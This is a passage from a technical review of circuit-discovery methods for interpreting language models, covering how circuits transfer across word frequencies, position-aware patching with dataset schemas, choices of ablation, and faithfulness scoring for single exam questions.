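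The universal core in the next table consists of the edges found in all five conditions.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Universal core's accuracy ÷ circuit's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.14 |

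In the largest model, circuits for rare and common words overlap by 0.366, but two circuits from the same band overlap by only 0.385. Almost all of the difference therefore comes from repeating the search, and the 0.366 is little evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently. Circuits from repeated searches also work about equally well. On test prompts from another sample of the same band, a circuit's accuracy averaged between 0.990 and 1.017 times its accuracy on prompts from its own sample. Every average overlap in the table is below the suggested threshold of 0.8, so low structural stability doesn't imply that a circuit works badly on new prompts.

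The universal core performs poorly in the largest model. But in the four larger models, adding the edges found in only three or four of the five conditions closed at least 99 percent of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit. The full circuit is itself a little less accurate than the model.

The team also tested whether the edges outside the universal core help mainly on their own band. They added these edges to the core and calculated

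transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions ÷ gain on the edges' own condition

An efficiency of 1 means the edges help equally everywhere. In Pythia-1.4B, the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, so the efficiency was 0.97. The lowest efficiency was 0.81, in Pythia-70M. The same number of random edges added almost nothing.

The paper describes the added edges as those found in only one condition. But in all five models, adding them closes the entire gap between the universal core and the full circuit when tested on their own condition, and a separate breakdown attributes almost none of that gap to single-condition edges. The test therefore probably added every edge of a circuit outside the universal core. If so, it is good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but weaker evidence about single-condition edges.

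Transfer also depended on direction. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 percent on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7 percent on rare words. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. That is plausible, but a circuit for common words still doesn't fully explain how the largest model copies rare ones.

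They repeated the main structural and transfer tests on subject–verb agreement, with 75 more circuits. The broader core again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The circuits had a statistically reliable advantage on their own band in only one of the five models, and it was just 1.9 percentage points. In most models, transfer was better in the opposite direction from the copying task, so the copying pattern isn't a general effect of word frequency.

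### Swapping activations and testing the method on a known difference

An interchange intervention tests the full model without using a circuit. The researchers ran the model on one copying prompt and, in one layer, replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from another prompt with a different target. They then counted how often the model produced the second prompt's target. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94 percent of the time even when the prompts came from different bands, and the rate for pairs from the same band differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

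The model can therefore use a vector computed from rare words in place of one computed from common words. But these results come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last or close to it in every model. By then the vector may already contain the answer, so two different computations that produce answers in the same form could also pass this test. This makes the test weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than the percentages suggest.

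Finding no difference means little if the method could never find one, so the team built a positive control, a case where they knew two mechanisms existed. They trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model must copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying, and disabling MLPs damaged only the memorised answers.

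With the same procedure, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their size alone, and transfer efficiency was −0.056, so the added edges did not help with the other rule. The method can clearly detect a difference this large, but attention and memorised tables are about as different as two mechanisms in a transformer can be. It is unknown whether the method could distinguish two similar mechanisms in a large pretrained model.

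### Scoring single edges or whole components

These conclusions depend on which edges carry clean activations when the researcher tests a circuit. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges do. In source-level evaluation, if the circuit contains at least one edge from a component, all of that component's outgoing edges do.

In Pythia-1.4B, an attention head in the first layer has 392 outgoing edges. If ACDC selects only one of them, source-level evaluation restores the other 391 too. The circuit's score then includes the effect of connections that the search rejected.

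*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the universal core's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B was about 12 percent at edge level and about 97 percent at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points. A complete circuit gains less at source level because its edge-level accuracy is already high.

Source-level scores can also hide a failure to transfer, because two circuits that use the same heads but connect them differently will look almost identical. Claims about connections therefore need edge-level scores, though source-level scores are reasonable for claims about components.

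### Several circuits for one dataset

Low overlap would be easier to interpret if each behaviour had only one good circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested this by searching deliberately for alternatives. They found one subgraph of GPT-2 small that performs IOI, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

loss = fidelity loss + λₛ · sparsity loss + λ_c · completeness loss + λₒ · overlap loss

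The fidelity loss favours subgraphs that do the task, the sparsity loss favours small ones, and the completeness loss favours those whose removal stops the rest of the model from doing the task. The overlap loss is the sum of σ(lₑ) over all edges e in the first subgraph, divided by the number of edges in the model. The search adjusts a number lₑ for each edge, and σ turns it into a value between 0 and 1, which is higher when the search is more likely to keep the edge. The λs weight the terms.

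The two resulting subgraphs have 1,158 and 1,289 edges. They share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 percent, while two random subgraphs of these sizes would share about 46. Both of the resulting subgraphs rank the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt, even with all other edges set to zero. The team also found a subgraph with just three edges, and could still find good alternatives after removing any one of those edges.

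Chen and colleagues argue that this differs from the backup name movers in the 2022 IOI circuit, because several mechanisms support the task during normal operation. Their figures make this less clear, because the second subgraph doesn't sustain performance when the first is removed. The rest of the model still contains 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges, but its accuracy is only 46 percent, no better than guessing between two names. The 96 shared edges may be essential to both subgraphs, or the remaining edges may interfere.

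The accuracy measure is also lenient, since a subgraph only has to rank one name above another. With about 32,000 edges to choose from and everything outside the subgraph set to zero, the search may assemble a route that plays little part in the intact model. The experiment still shows that two subgraphs with almost no overlap can pass common tests on the same data. Low overlap between the circuits found for different templates is therefore not enough to show that the model uses different mechanisms.

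### How far the two studies disagree

The template study varied the layout of the prompt, while the frequency study varied how common the words were. The main copying prompts all have the same layout, so they would count as one template in the template study. It is quite possible that a model uses one mechanism for both rare and common words in the same layout, but needs another when the relevant noun moves.

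Removing the ten distractors was the closest the frequency study came to changing a template. In Pythia-160M, the circuit found without distractors scored 82.7 percent on its own prompts and 80.4 percent on the standard ones, which the paper counts as near-complete transfer. But the standard circuit scored 92.4 percent on the standard prompts, 12 points higher. It also scored higher on the prompts without distractors, 88.9 percent to 82.7 percent. This pattern resembles the one-way transfers that Rai and colleagues found between variants of a task.

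*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also suggests that wording matters, reporting that circuits for single IOI prompts form families that follow the template. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recounts, the same name mover head can carry different signals in different templates, so high overlap between circuits doesn't prove that their mechanisms are the same either.

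On the current evidence, the template study is right that a circuit from one template may not cover another, but it has not shown that a task needs a new mechanism for every template. Different edges are poor evidence of different mechanisms, as the frequency study argues. But its finding that the circuits are interchangeable applies to changes in word frequency within fixed patterns and does not extend to natural text, where layout and wording also change.

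*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a design that could help close this gap. It covers six tasks, including real grade-school science questions, and starts from a separate circuit for each of 1,000 inputs. It then builds a consensus circuit from every component that appears in at least a chosen share P of those circuits, and tests it on 200 held-out inputs. Raising P shows how much the inputs have in common. But if 30 percent of the inputs need a second mechanism, any P above 0.3 can remove the components that only those inputs use.

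### Checks to run, in order

A researcher who has found different circuits on two kinds of input can work through these checks, starting with the cheapest.

1. Find each circuit at least three times on fresh samples, or five times for models with a billion or more parameters, as the frequency study recommends. Use the same method and settings throughout. If circuits from different inputs overlap about as much as repeats on the same input, the edges give no reason to suspect two mechanisms.
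2. Compare the overlap with chance. Two random circuits that each keep a fraction p of the edges have an expected overlap of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.03 if they keep 5 percent and 0.18 if they keep 30 percent.
3. Score each circuit at edge level on its own inputs, and drop any that do not reproduce the model's behaviour there.
4. Run the transfer test from the previous section in both directions. If both succeed, treat the circuits as interchangeable for this measure. If only one does, check whether the better circuit is simply larger.
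5. Keep the edges that appear in most of the repeats and most of the conditions, and test this core alone on each kind of input. A core that works everywhere is a better candidate for a general explanation than any single circuit.
6. If transfer fails, search for a second circuit on the same inputs, either with another method or with a penalty on overlap. An alternative that transfers would show that the first failure came from the choice of edges.
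7. If the failure remains, swap activations between the two kinds of input in the full model, in the middle layers as well as the late ones, and look for components whose removal harms only one kind. This is the most direct evidence of two mechanisms, and it is how the frequency study confirmed the two rules in its positive control.

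## Preparing natural inputs: matching positions and choosing corrupted inputs

All of these checks require a researcher to find a circuit on each kind of input. This is harder on natural text because positions don't line up across sentences and most sentences come without a corrupted copy, as described in the first section.

### What summing over positions loses

EAP and EAP-IG sidestep the first obstacle by ignoring positions. Each edge gets one score per prompt, the sum of its scores at every token. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, illustrate how this can go wrong with a prompt of two tokens:

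| Edge | Score at position 1 | Score at position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | −10 | 12 | 2 |

Edge A matters most at both positions but ranks last because its two effects cancel. Summing can also mislead when no score is negative. If A scores 2 and 0 while B scores 1.5 at both positions, B ranks higher with a total of 3 to A's 2, although A has the largest single effect.

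To measure cancellation, the team ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI twice, once by summing absolute scores across positions and once by summing signed scores, so that positive and negative scores could cancel. The top 1 percent of edges differed in 17.1 percent of entries between the two rankings, compared with 3.9 percent when only the sample of prompts changed. Cancellation is therefore a problem on this task, though most of the top edges are the same in both rankings.

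### Scoring each edge at each position

Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives every head and MLP a separate node at each token. Edges within one position get the usual EAP score. The new part is the edges between positions, which exist only inside attention heads. When a head at position t reads from an earlier position s, PEAP scores three edges:

1. For the value edge, it replaces the value at s with the one from the corrupted run and keeps the attention weights.
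2. For the key edge, it replaces the key at s and recomputes the attention weights.
3. For the query edge, it replaces the query at t, but only where the head compares it with the key at s, and recomputes the weights.

Each replacement changes the head's output. As in EAP, the score is this change multiplied by the gradient of the behaviour measure, here taken with respect to that output. In a name mover head, the score of the value edge from "Mary" to the final "to" measures the effect of the copied content, while the score of the query edge measures the effect of the signal that makes the head attend to "Mary".

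With positions included, the graph for GPT-2 small on an average IOI prompt has about 593,000 edges, some 18 times as many as without them, and the graph for Llama-3 8B has about 25.7 million. To build a circuit, the researchers start at the final output and repeatedly add the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. They then delete any node with no path back to the input tokens.

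### A schema for two sentences of different length

Position scores can only be averaged across prompts if a position has the same role in each of them. The ninth word is "John" in both "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and the invented sentence "On Tuesday, just after Mary and her brother John had finished lunch at the café, John handed the last apple to", but it is the second mention of John in the former and the first in the latter.

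Haklay and colleagues solve this with a dataset schema, a list of roles that divides every prompt into consecutive spans. A schema for these two sentences, adapted from their IOI schema, could look like this:

| Role | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | When | On Tuesday, just after |
| Recipient | Mary | Mary |
| Link | and | and her brother |
| Giver, first mention | John | John |
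| Next word | went | had |
| Rest of the event | to the store, | finished lunch at the café, |
| Giver, second mention | John | John |
| Giving | gave an apple | handed the last apple |
| Final word | to | to |

The word after the first "John" has its own role because the 2022 circuit uses that position. Researchers then treat each role as if it were a single token:

score of a schema edge = average over prompts of Σ (scores of the matching token-level edges)

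For example, in a given head, the edge from "rest of the event" to "final word" collects the scores from all the tokens in "to the store," or "finished lunch at the café," depending on the prompt. To test the circuit on a prompt, the researchers expand each schema edge back into the token-level edges it represents.

This sum keeps the signs of the scores, so effects can still cancel within a long span. The roles must also appear in the same order in every prompt. A schema that puts Mary before John doesn't fit prompts where John comes first, so Haklay and colleagues split IOI into two datasets. One schema could cover both orders by putting the two names in a single span, but that would mix the signals the analysis is meant to separate.

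A deeper problem with natural text is that the model may process two spans differently even when they play the same role for a reader. The invented sentence from the first section, "Mary came by the shop with John on Tuesday, and before they left he gave the apple he'd been saving to", fits the schema if the opening is left empty and "he" counts as the second mention. But "he" doesn't repeat a name, so the duplicate token heads have nothing to detect.

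### Letting a language model write the schema

Writing schemas by hand is slow, so the team automated the process with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model:

1. The language model sees three groups of five prompts and proposes a schema for each group.
2. It then sees all 15 prompts with the three proposals and merges them into one schema.
3. It applies the merged schema to the sampled prompts. If this fails on 20 percent or more of them, the process starts again.
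4. It labels every prompt in the dataset. A script rejects a labelling if the roles are out of order or a token doesn't belong to exactly one span.

These steps don't depend on the model under study, so the schema might merge tokens that this model treats differently. To prevent this, the researchers can add a mask marking the important tokens in each prompt. They multiply each token's embedding by the gradient of the behaviour measure, take the size of the result, apply a softmax across the prompt, and mark tokens that score above 1/n in a prompt of n tokens. On the year task ("The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17"), the language model put all four digits of the first year in one span without the mask. With the mask, it separated the century from the last two digits, as the human schema does.

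In the best of three runs for each setting, between 92.4 and 100 percent of labellings were valid. A person who applied the same schemas agreed with 81.5 to 100 percent of the spans. Single runs were less reliable, and in one, only 48.1 percent of labellings were valid.

### How much smaller the circuits are

The team tested PEAP on the year task and IOI in GPT-2 small, and on IOI and a gender-bias task in Llama-3 8B, using 500 prompts to find circuits and 500 to test them. They mainly measured how often the circuit and the full model predict the same token. Position-aware circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes in every case. On the year task, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness. Schemas written with the mask did about as well as human-written ones, and slightly better on IOI in Llama.

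Part of the gain probably comes from how edges are counted. A circuit without positions has to include an edge at every token or at none, so one edge may count 12 times on a 12-token prompt. Counting this way is fair if the aim is to describe what happens at each position, but it doesn't mean the circuit involves 12 times as many components.

The gender-bias task shows why small size alone is a poor goal for a circuit. Its prompts end with a question about who a pronoun refers to, and the team kept only those on which Llama gives the stereotyped, wrong answer. Small circuits often gave the right answer, and only larger ones reproduced the model's mistake.

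All three tasks also use templates (one for the years task, 15 for IOI and 33 for gender bias). The experiments therefore show that schemas can handle differences in length within a shared structure, but not whether a useful schema exists for sentences written by different people on different subjects.

### Learning where to intervene

A schema fixes the positions before the search begins, whereas *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose them. HyperDAS looks for the directions in one layer's residual stream that carry a concept, such as the country a city is in, which is a narrower goal than finding a circuit.

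The second network receives a description of the concept and reads the target model's activations on two prompts, for example "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris". It scores every pairing of a token in one prompt with a token in the other, and here selects "nna" (the end of "Vienna") and "Paris". It also selects a set of directions, the rows of a matrix R. The researchers then change the vector h at "nna" using the vector h′ at "Paris":

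new h = h + Rᵀ(Rh′ − Rh)

This replaces only the part of h that lies along the chosen directions. If those directions encode the country, the target model should complete "Vienna is in" with "France". The two prompts don't need the same length or structure, which is an advantage on natural text.

The RAVEL benchmark tests whether an intervention changes one attribute of an entity and leaves the others alone. With Llama-3 8B, HyperDAS averaged 84.7 percent across these two goals, compared with 76.0 percent for a method that always intervenes at the entity's last token. For Nobel laureates and occupations, however, HyperDAS changed the target attribute no more often than the fixed-position method did, and scored higher only because it disturbed other attributes less.

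The network selected more than one token 53 percent of the time, so a single hand-picked position may often be too few. But a network that can choose freely may find places where an edit works instead of places where the model normally keeps the information. For cities with three-token names, it usually read from the last token but wrote to the second-last. A single network trained on all entity types scored 54.8 in a version that treated both prompts alike, barely above the 50 that an intervention with no effect would get. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false positives and limit the network in several ways, such as forcing one-to-one token pairings at test time.

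HyperDAS also needs about 2.4 times the training compute of the fixed-position method. Each training pair must be labeled with the output that the swap should produce, so HyperDAS still depends on suitable second prompts even though it helps with matching positions.

### What to put in place of an activation

Someone who has no corrupted copy can replace activations in other ways. Each option removes something different:

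| Replacement | What it removes | How it can produce unusual activations |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component wrote, including anything it writes on all inputs | Later layers may depend on that constant part |
| Mean over many inputs | What sets this input apart from the average | The average may be a vector that no real input produces |
| Resample from an unrelated input | Everything specific to this input, while adding content from the other | Each vector is real, but vectors from different texts may clash |
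| Single-token swap | The chosen contrast and whatever depends on it | The edited sentence may be odd, and patching still mixes two runs |
| Minimal pair written by a language model | The intended contrast, plus anything else the writer changed | The text is fluent, but extra changes bring in other differences |

The last column follows from how each replacement works, and the size of these effects on natural text is largely unknown. There is clearer evidence that the choice changes the result. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found IOI circuits with EAP-IG and scored each one twice, once by patching everything outside it from the corrupted run and once by setting everything outside it to zero:

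| Model | Patching | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The four circuits are almost equally good when measured by patching, but Gemma's looks like a failure when measured by zero ablation. The high patching scores are not surprising, because the circuits keep about 70 percent of each model's heads and MLPs. The choice of measure can also change the ranking of discovery methods. Of six methods tested in GPT-2 small, CD-T ranked fourth by patching and first by zero ablation.

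Refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, studied using harmful and harmless requests, was a harder case. The circuit recovered 85 percent of the gap under patching but scored −2.61 under zero ablation, meaning it favoured compliance more than the full model does on harmless requests. The researchers interpreted this as a tendency of the isolated circuit to comply. However, zeroing 108 of the model's 364 components may have broken the model, and the score doesn't show which explanation is right.

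Mean ablation is useful when no single contrast captures the behaviour. Haklay and colleagues used it for gender bias because changing the pronoun, the professions or both would each isolate a different part of the computation. They averaged activations over 16 prompts covering all four combinations of gender and stereotype. On natural text, the reference set is hard to choose. Averages over unrelated text also remove the sentence's topic and grammar, so the circuit will include components that handle those. Resampling from unrelated text has the same problem and adds random variation between draws.

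Swapping a single token gives the most specific result, but that result covers only the contrast between the two tokens. In the year task, the usual corrupted prompt changes the first year to one ending in "01". Using a different measure, Ferrando and Voita (2024) found in *Information Flow Routes* that the heads responsible for picking a later year are about as important on these prompts as on the originals, but less important when the year ends in "00". Their conclusion that patching is fragile goes a little too far, because a head can be equally active on two prompts and still write different things, and patching with "01" had already found these heads. Researchers should still try more than one swap before treating a circuit as the explanation of a behaviour.

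Language models could write minimal pairs for text that no simple rule covers. But a model prompted only to reverse the answer might also rephrase the sentence, and edge attribution would then credit edges that respond to the rephrasing. It makes sense to check that the two versions have the same number of tokens and differ in only one place, and that the logit difference falls. There is little direct evidence on how circuits from such pairs compare with circuits from hand-written ones.

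### Tracing information without a corrupted input

Information flow routes, the 2024 method that Ferrando and Voita used for this comparison, avoid the problem by not patching at all. The method starts from the vector at the last layer and asks which of the vectors added together there contributed most. It keeps those above a threshold, then repeats the step for each one, working down towards the input. If y is the sum and zⱼ is one of the vectors in it, then

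proximity of zⱼ = max(‖y‖ − ‖zⱼ − y‖, 0)

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by the total proximity of all the vectors gives each one's importance. Suppose y = (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 0). The size of y is 4, and the two vectors lie at distances 1 and 3 from it, so their proximities are 3 and 1 and their importances are 0.75 and 0.25.

The method needs only one forward pass and took 5 seconds on 50 IOI prompts, compared with a published time of 8 minutes for ACDC. The gap with edge attribution would be much smaller, since that also needs only a few passes. More importantly, researchers can use the method on any text. Ferrando and Voita ran it with Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences from C4, a collection of web pages, and found heads that join the pieces of a split word and others that matter mainly for code or for languages other than English. They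 also found that most layers add almost nothing at the first full stop in a text, even when it only ends an abbreviation such as "St.". A study limited to one template could easily have missed this.

The method's drawback is that it doesn't isolate a behaviour. On IOI it recovered most of the heads from the 2022 circuit, but also several that were active on almost every prompt. These disappeared from the results only when the researchers subtracted the results for contrasting prompts, which again requires a corrupted input. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models that used both approaches, also reports that this method found larger circuits with more generic components than patching did.

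Importance here also measures what a component contributes to a vector, not the causal effect of removing the component on the output. A component that mainly cancels what others wrote gets an importance of zero, even though removing it could change the output a lot. The calculation also treats attention weights as constants, so it can show that a name mover head copied "Mary" but not why the head attended to "Mary". Later sections cover ACC++ and attribution graphs, two newer approaches that need no corrupted input.

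### Turning a dataset into a discovery task

CircuitKIT, a software library that Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, automates much of this preparation. A user supplies a table of examples and writes a prompt pattern whose slots refer to its columns, such as "The capital of {country} is". If the table has no column of corrupted prompts, the library can try to create them by swapping a named entity, replacing a word with another of the same part of speech, or reversing subject and object. There may be nothing for these rules to change in instruction-style or safety-related prompts, so the developers recommend that users write their own for those.

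Before discovery, the library checks, among other things, whether each pair has equal token counts, whether the answer is a single token, and whether the model gets enough examples right. By default, it then drops pairs of unequal length, which removed 69 of 334 examples in the refusal experiment. This filter protects the scores from misaligned tokens, but the remaining examples may be shorter or simpler than those in the original dataset, so a researcher should compare the two sets before claiming that a circuit covers the whole dataset.

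Users without corrupted prompts can use CD-T, which tracks how much each component contributes to the prediction, or IBCircuit, which trains a mask to keep as little of the model as possible while preserving its behaviour. Across all 334 refusal examples, an IBCircuit circuit with 70 percent of the scored neurons gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the full model. However, without corrupted prompts for contrast, it is hard to tell which of those neurons are specific to refusal. On IOI, none of CD-T's 15 highest-ranked components was among the 15 known IOI heads used for comparison, although its circuit scored well under both patching and zero ablation.

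## Finding and scoring a circuit for one natural query

Suppose a model reads about a 35-year-old man with sarcoidosis whose legs hurt when he puts weight on them, and picks a damaged hip joint from four possible causes. A circuit averaged over many exam questions may not show how the model reached this answer. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) therefore look for a separate query circuit for each question, which is a subset of the model's own edges that reproduces its answer to that single input. Unlike the attribution graphs in a later section, query circuits don't require training a second network to imitate the model.

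Their main model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges. They tested it on arithmetic, on 1,172 hard questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), and on nine subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They also tested GPT-2 small on IOI.

### One circuit for a whole set of questions

The alternative is to look for one circuit that covers many natural questions. Mueller and colleagues did this in their 2025 benchmark with ARC, which has about 5,000 easy and 2,500 hard questions. They scored circuits only in models that answer at least 75 percent of the questions correctly, which left two models for the easy questions and one for the hard ones.

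Their main score, the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD), is the average distance from perfect faithfulness quoted in the first section, so 0 is best. The table sets the Llama figures given there beside other methods and a second model:

| Method | Gemma-2 2B, easy | Llama-3.1 8B, easy | Llama-3.1 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
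| EAP-IG, blending the inputs | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending the activations | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Information flow routes | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Plain EAP does as well as or slightly better than EAP-IG here. Information flow routes, which need no corrupted input, do about as badly as random edges. The test favours the other methods, though, because it patches in activations from the same kind of corrupted input that they use to find circuits. The best later entry in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* improved the Gemma score to 0.03, but its team submitted nothing for Llama on ARC.

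A circuit with a low distance on ARC may not explain how the model knows the science. The corrupted questions have different option letters or a different order of options. Wu and Barez argue that circuits found this way consist mostly of edges that match an answer to its letter. All the questions share that step, which may be why one circuit can cover them. Mueller and colleagues separately studied how the model gets from the position of the right option to its letter on the same questions, and left open how it finds that position.

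To study how the model chooses between the options, Wu and Barez keep the options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?". The edges that matter are then those that relate the question to the options. This is closer to what a user wants explained, but the replacement is usually shorter or longer than the original question. EAP-IG blends the two prompts token by token, so they need padding or some other alignment first.

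### Why task methods fail on one question

Edge attribution works much worse on one prompt than on a dataset. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 1,000-edge circuits found on single prompts recovered less than 50 percent of the model's performance on average, while the circuit of the same size for the whole task recovered about 65 percent. On MMLU astronomy questions, EAP-IG's circuits beat randomly chosen ones only once they included about 100,000 edges, or 26 percent of the model.

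Wu and Barez give two reasons for this. The first is gradient noise. An edge that carries nothing relevant can still get a high score on one input because the slope there happens to be steep. Such accidents mostly average out over a dataset of 1,000 prompts, since an irrelevant edge rarely scores high on all of them, but a single prompt leaves nothing to average. One team in the shared task saw a related problem on datasets, where the same edge could have a positive score in one sample and a negative score in another. They resampled the data many times and dropped the edges whose sign kept changing, but this requires many examples of the same task.

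The second reason is that edges have combined effects. Edge attribution scores each edge as if it were the only one to change. Suppose two edges carry the same clue about the patient's hip, and either is enough for the right answer. Patching just one changes nothing, so both score close to zero, even though the model would lose the right answer if both were patched. A score can also be too high, when an edge is useful only together with another edge that the circuit leaves out.

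More precise scores for single edges don't solve the second problem. Wu and Barez increased the number of integrated-gradients steps to 1,000 without improving the circuits. Even exact patching has this weakness. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, its circuits for IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B had a distance of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG, though the team used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow.

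### How the usual score breaks

The standard faithfulness ratio, which divides the circuit's gain over the corrupted baseline by the full model's gain, is also unreliable on single questions. Wu and Barez illustrate this with three MMLU marketing questions. The middle columns show the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones:

| Question | Edges in circuit | Model | Model, corrupted question | Circuit | Faithfulness | NDF |
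|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1, the real question barely changes the model's preference, so the ratio divides by a small number: (0.10 + 0.16) / (−0.04 + 0.16) = 0.26 / 0.12, or about 2.2. (The published scores differ slightly because they use unrounded values.)

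On Question 2, the model does better when the question is missing. Both parts of the ratio are negative (−0.30 / −0.22), and the score is above 1. This score alone would suggest that the circuit favours the correct option more than the model does, but the circuit favours it less.

On question 3, the model's output favours the correct option by 0.53 even without the question, possibly because of a bias towards certain answer positions. The circuit falls far below this baseline, so its score is negative.

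Their replacement is Normalized Deviation Faithfulness, or NDF. In the notation used earlier, with m for the behaviour measure, G for the full model, C for the circuit and ∅ for the corrupted baseline, it is

NDF = 1 − min( |m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(∅)|, 1 )

The fraction is the distance between circuit and model, divided by the effect of corrupting the question. For question 2, this is 0.08 / 0.22 = 0.36, which gives an NDF of 0.64 (0.68 with unrounded values). For questions 1 and 3, the fractions are 0.14 / 0.12 and 1.09 / 0.43. Both exceed 1, so the formula caps them at 1 and the NDF is 0.

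NDF is closely related to CMD. If f is the usual faithfulness, then NDF = 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1). NDF equals f when f is between 0 and 1, falls from 1 to 0 as f rises from 1 to 2, and is 0 everywhere else.

This makes the scores easier to average and plot, but it hides differences between circuits. Circuits with faithfulness of 0.6 and 1.4 both get 0.6, although the first undershoots and the second overshoots. The circuits for questions 1 and 3 both get 0, although the first misses the model's preference by 0.14 and the second by 1.09. Mueller and colleagues left their own scores unbounded to avoid losing information.

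The cap also doesn't remove the small denominator. A miss of 0.14 gives an NDF of 0 on question 1, but the same miss on question 3 would give 1 − 0.14 / 0.43 = 0.67. The plain distance |m(G) − m(C)| is therefore worth reporting next to the NDF, along with the size of the gap it was divided by.

Another weakness is that the measure is based on the correct option instead of the one the model chose. The averages include even the questions the model gets wrong, such as question 1. If the correct answer is A, the model chooses B and the circuit chooses C, the circuit can still get a high score. To explain a mistake, a researcher should instead compare the model's chosen option with the others.

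### Where extreme scores come from

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* studied how much faithfulness varies from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. The prompts were subject–verb agreement examples that all followed the pattern "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]". The researchers found a separate circuit for each prompt, each with a target of 826 edges. They did this to rule out averaging as the cause of extreme scores, since a circuit found on many prompts will suit some better than others.

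Most circuits had a faithfulness close to 1, but one was off by about 20. Adding edges to this circuit didn't steadily bring its faithfulness closer to 1. The distance was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 with more.

The worst scores mostly come from dividing by a tiny gap, as described in the section on transfer tests. On the prompts with the smallest gaps, the distance between circuit and model before this division tended to be smaller than on other prompts. The same general pattern held across three tasks and two models, with some exceptions.

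Division does not fully explain this. The highest-ranking edges contribute much more when the model's preference is strong than when it is weak, while the many low-ranking edges contribute about the same. The researchers call this selective contribution scaling. When the preference is weak, a circuit of fixed size therefore leaves out a larger share of the total, even though the missing amount is small.

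They conclude that the variation is largely harmless, and recommend scoring a dataset by dividing the sum of the circuit's gaps by the sum of the model's. Suppose the model's gaps on two prompts are 3.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 2.7 and 0.5. The separate scores are 0.9 and 5, which average 2.95, but the ratio of the sums is 3.2 / 3.1 = 1.03. The ratio of the sums is less sensitive to the prompt where the model's gap is small, but it lets the circuit's undershoot of 0.3 on the first prompt nearly cancel its overshoot of 0.4 on the second.

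The choice between these two averages may explain part of the IOI result above. The 50 percent for single-prompt circuits is an average of separate scores, whereas the 65 percent for the task circuit measures performance on the whole dataset, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

"Largely harmless" is also harder to accept for natural questions than for templates. In a template, a small gap usually means the model has a weak preference. On an exam question, it can also mean the model answers largely from the options, without using the question. The corrupted input then leaves most of the real cause in place, so no circuit found with it will explain the answer. It would be better to count such questions separately than to score them.

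### Best-of-N sampling

Wu and Barez noticed that when EAP-IG failed to find a good circuit on a prompt, it sometimes succeeded on a paraphrase, and that the paraphrase's circuit also worked on the original. Their method, Best-of-N sampling, uses this as follows:

1. Write nine paraphrases of the question. For MMLU and ARC, GPT-4o rewrites the question and leaves the options alone. For arithmetic, the researchers reorder the numbers, and for IOI they simply take nine other prompts from the dataset.
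2. Score every edge with EAP-IG, separately on the original and on each paraphrase.
3. Choose a circuit size and build ten circuits, each from the highest-scoring edges in one of the ten lists.
4. Run all ten circuits on the original question and keep the one with the highest NDF.

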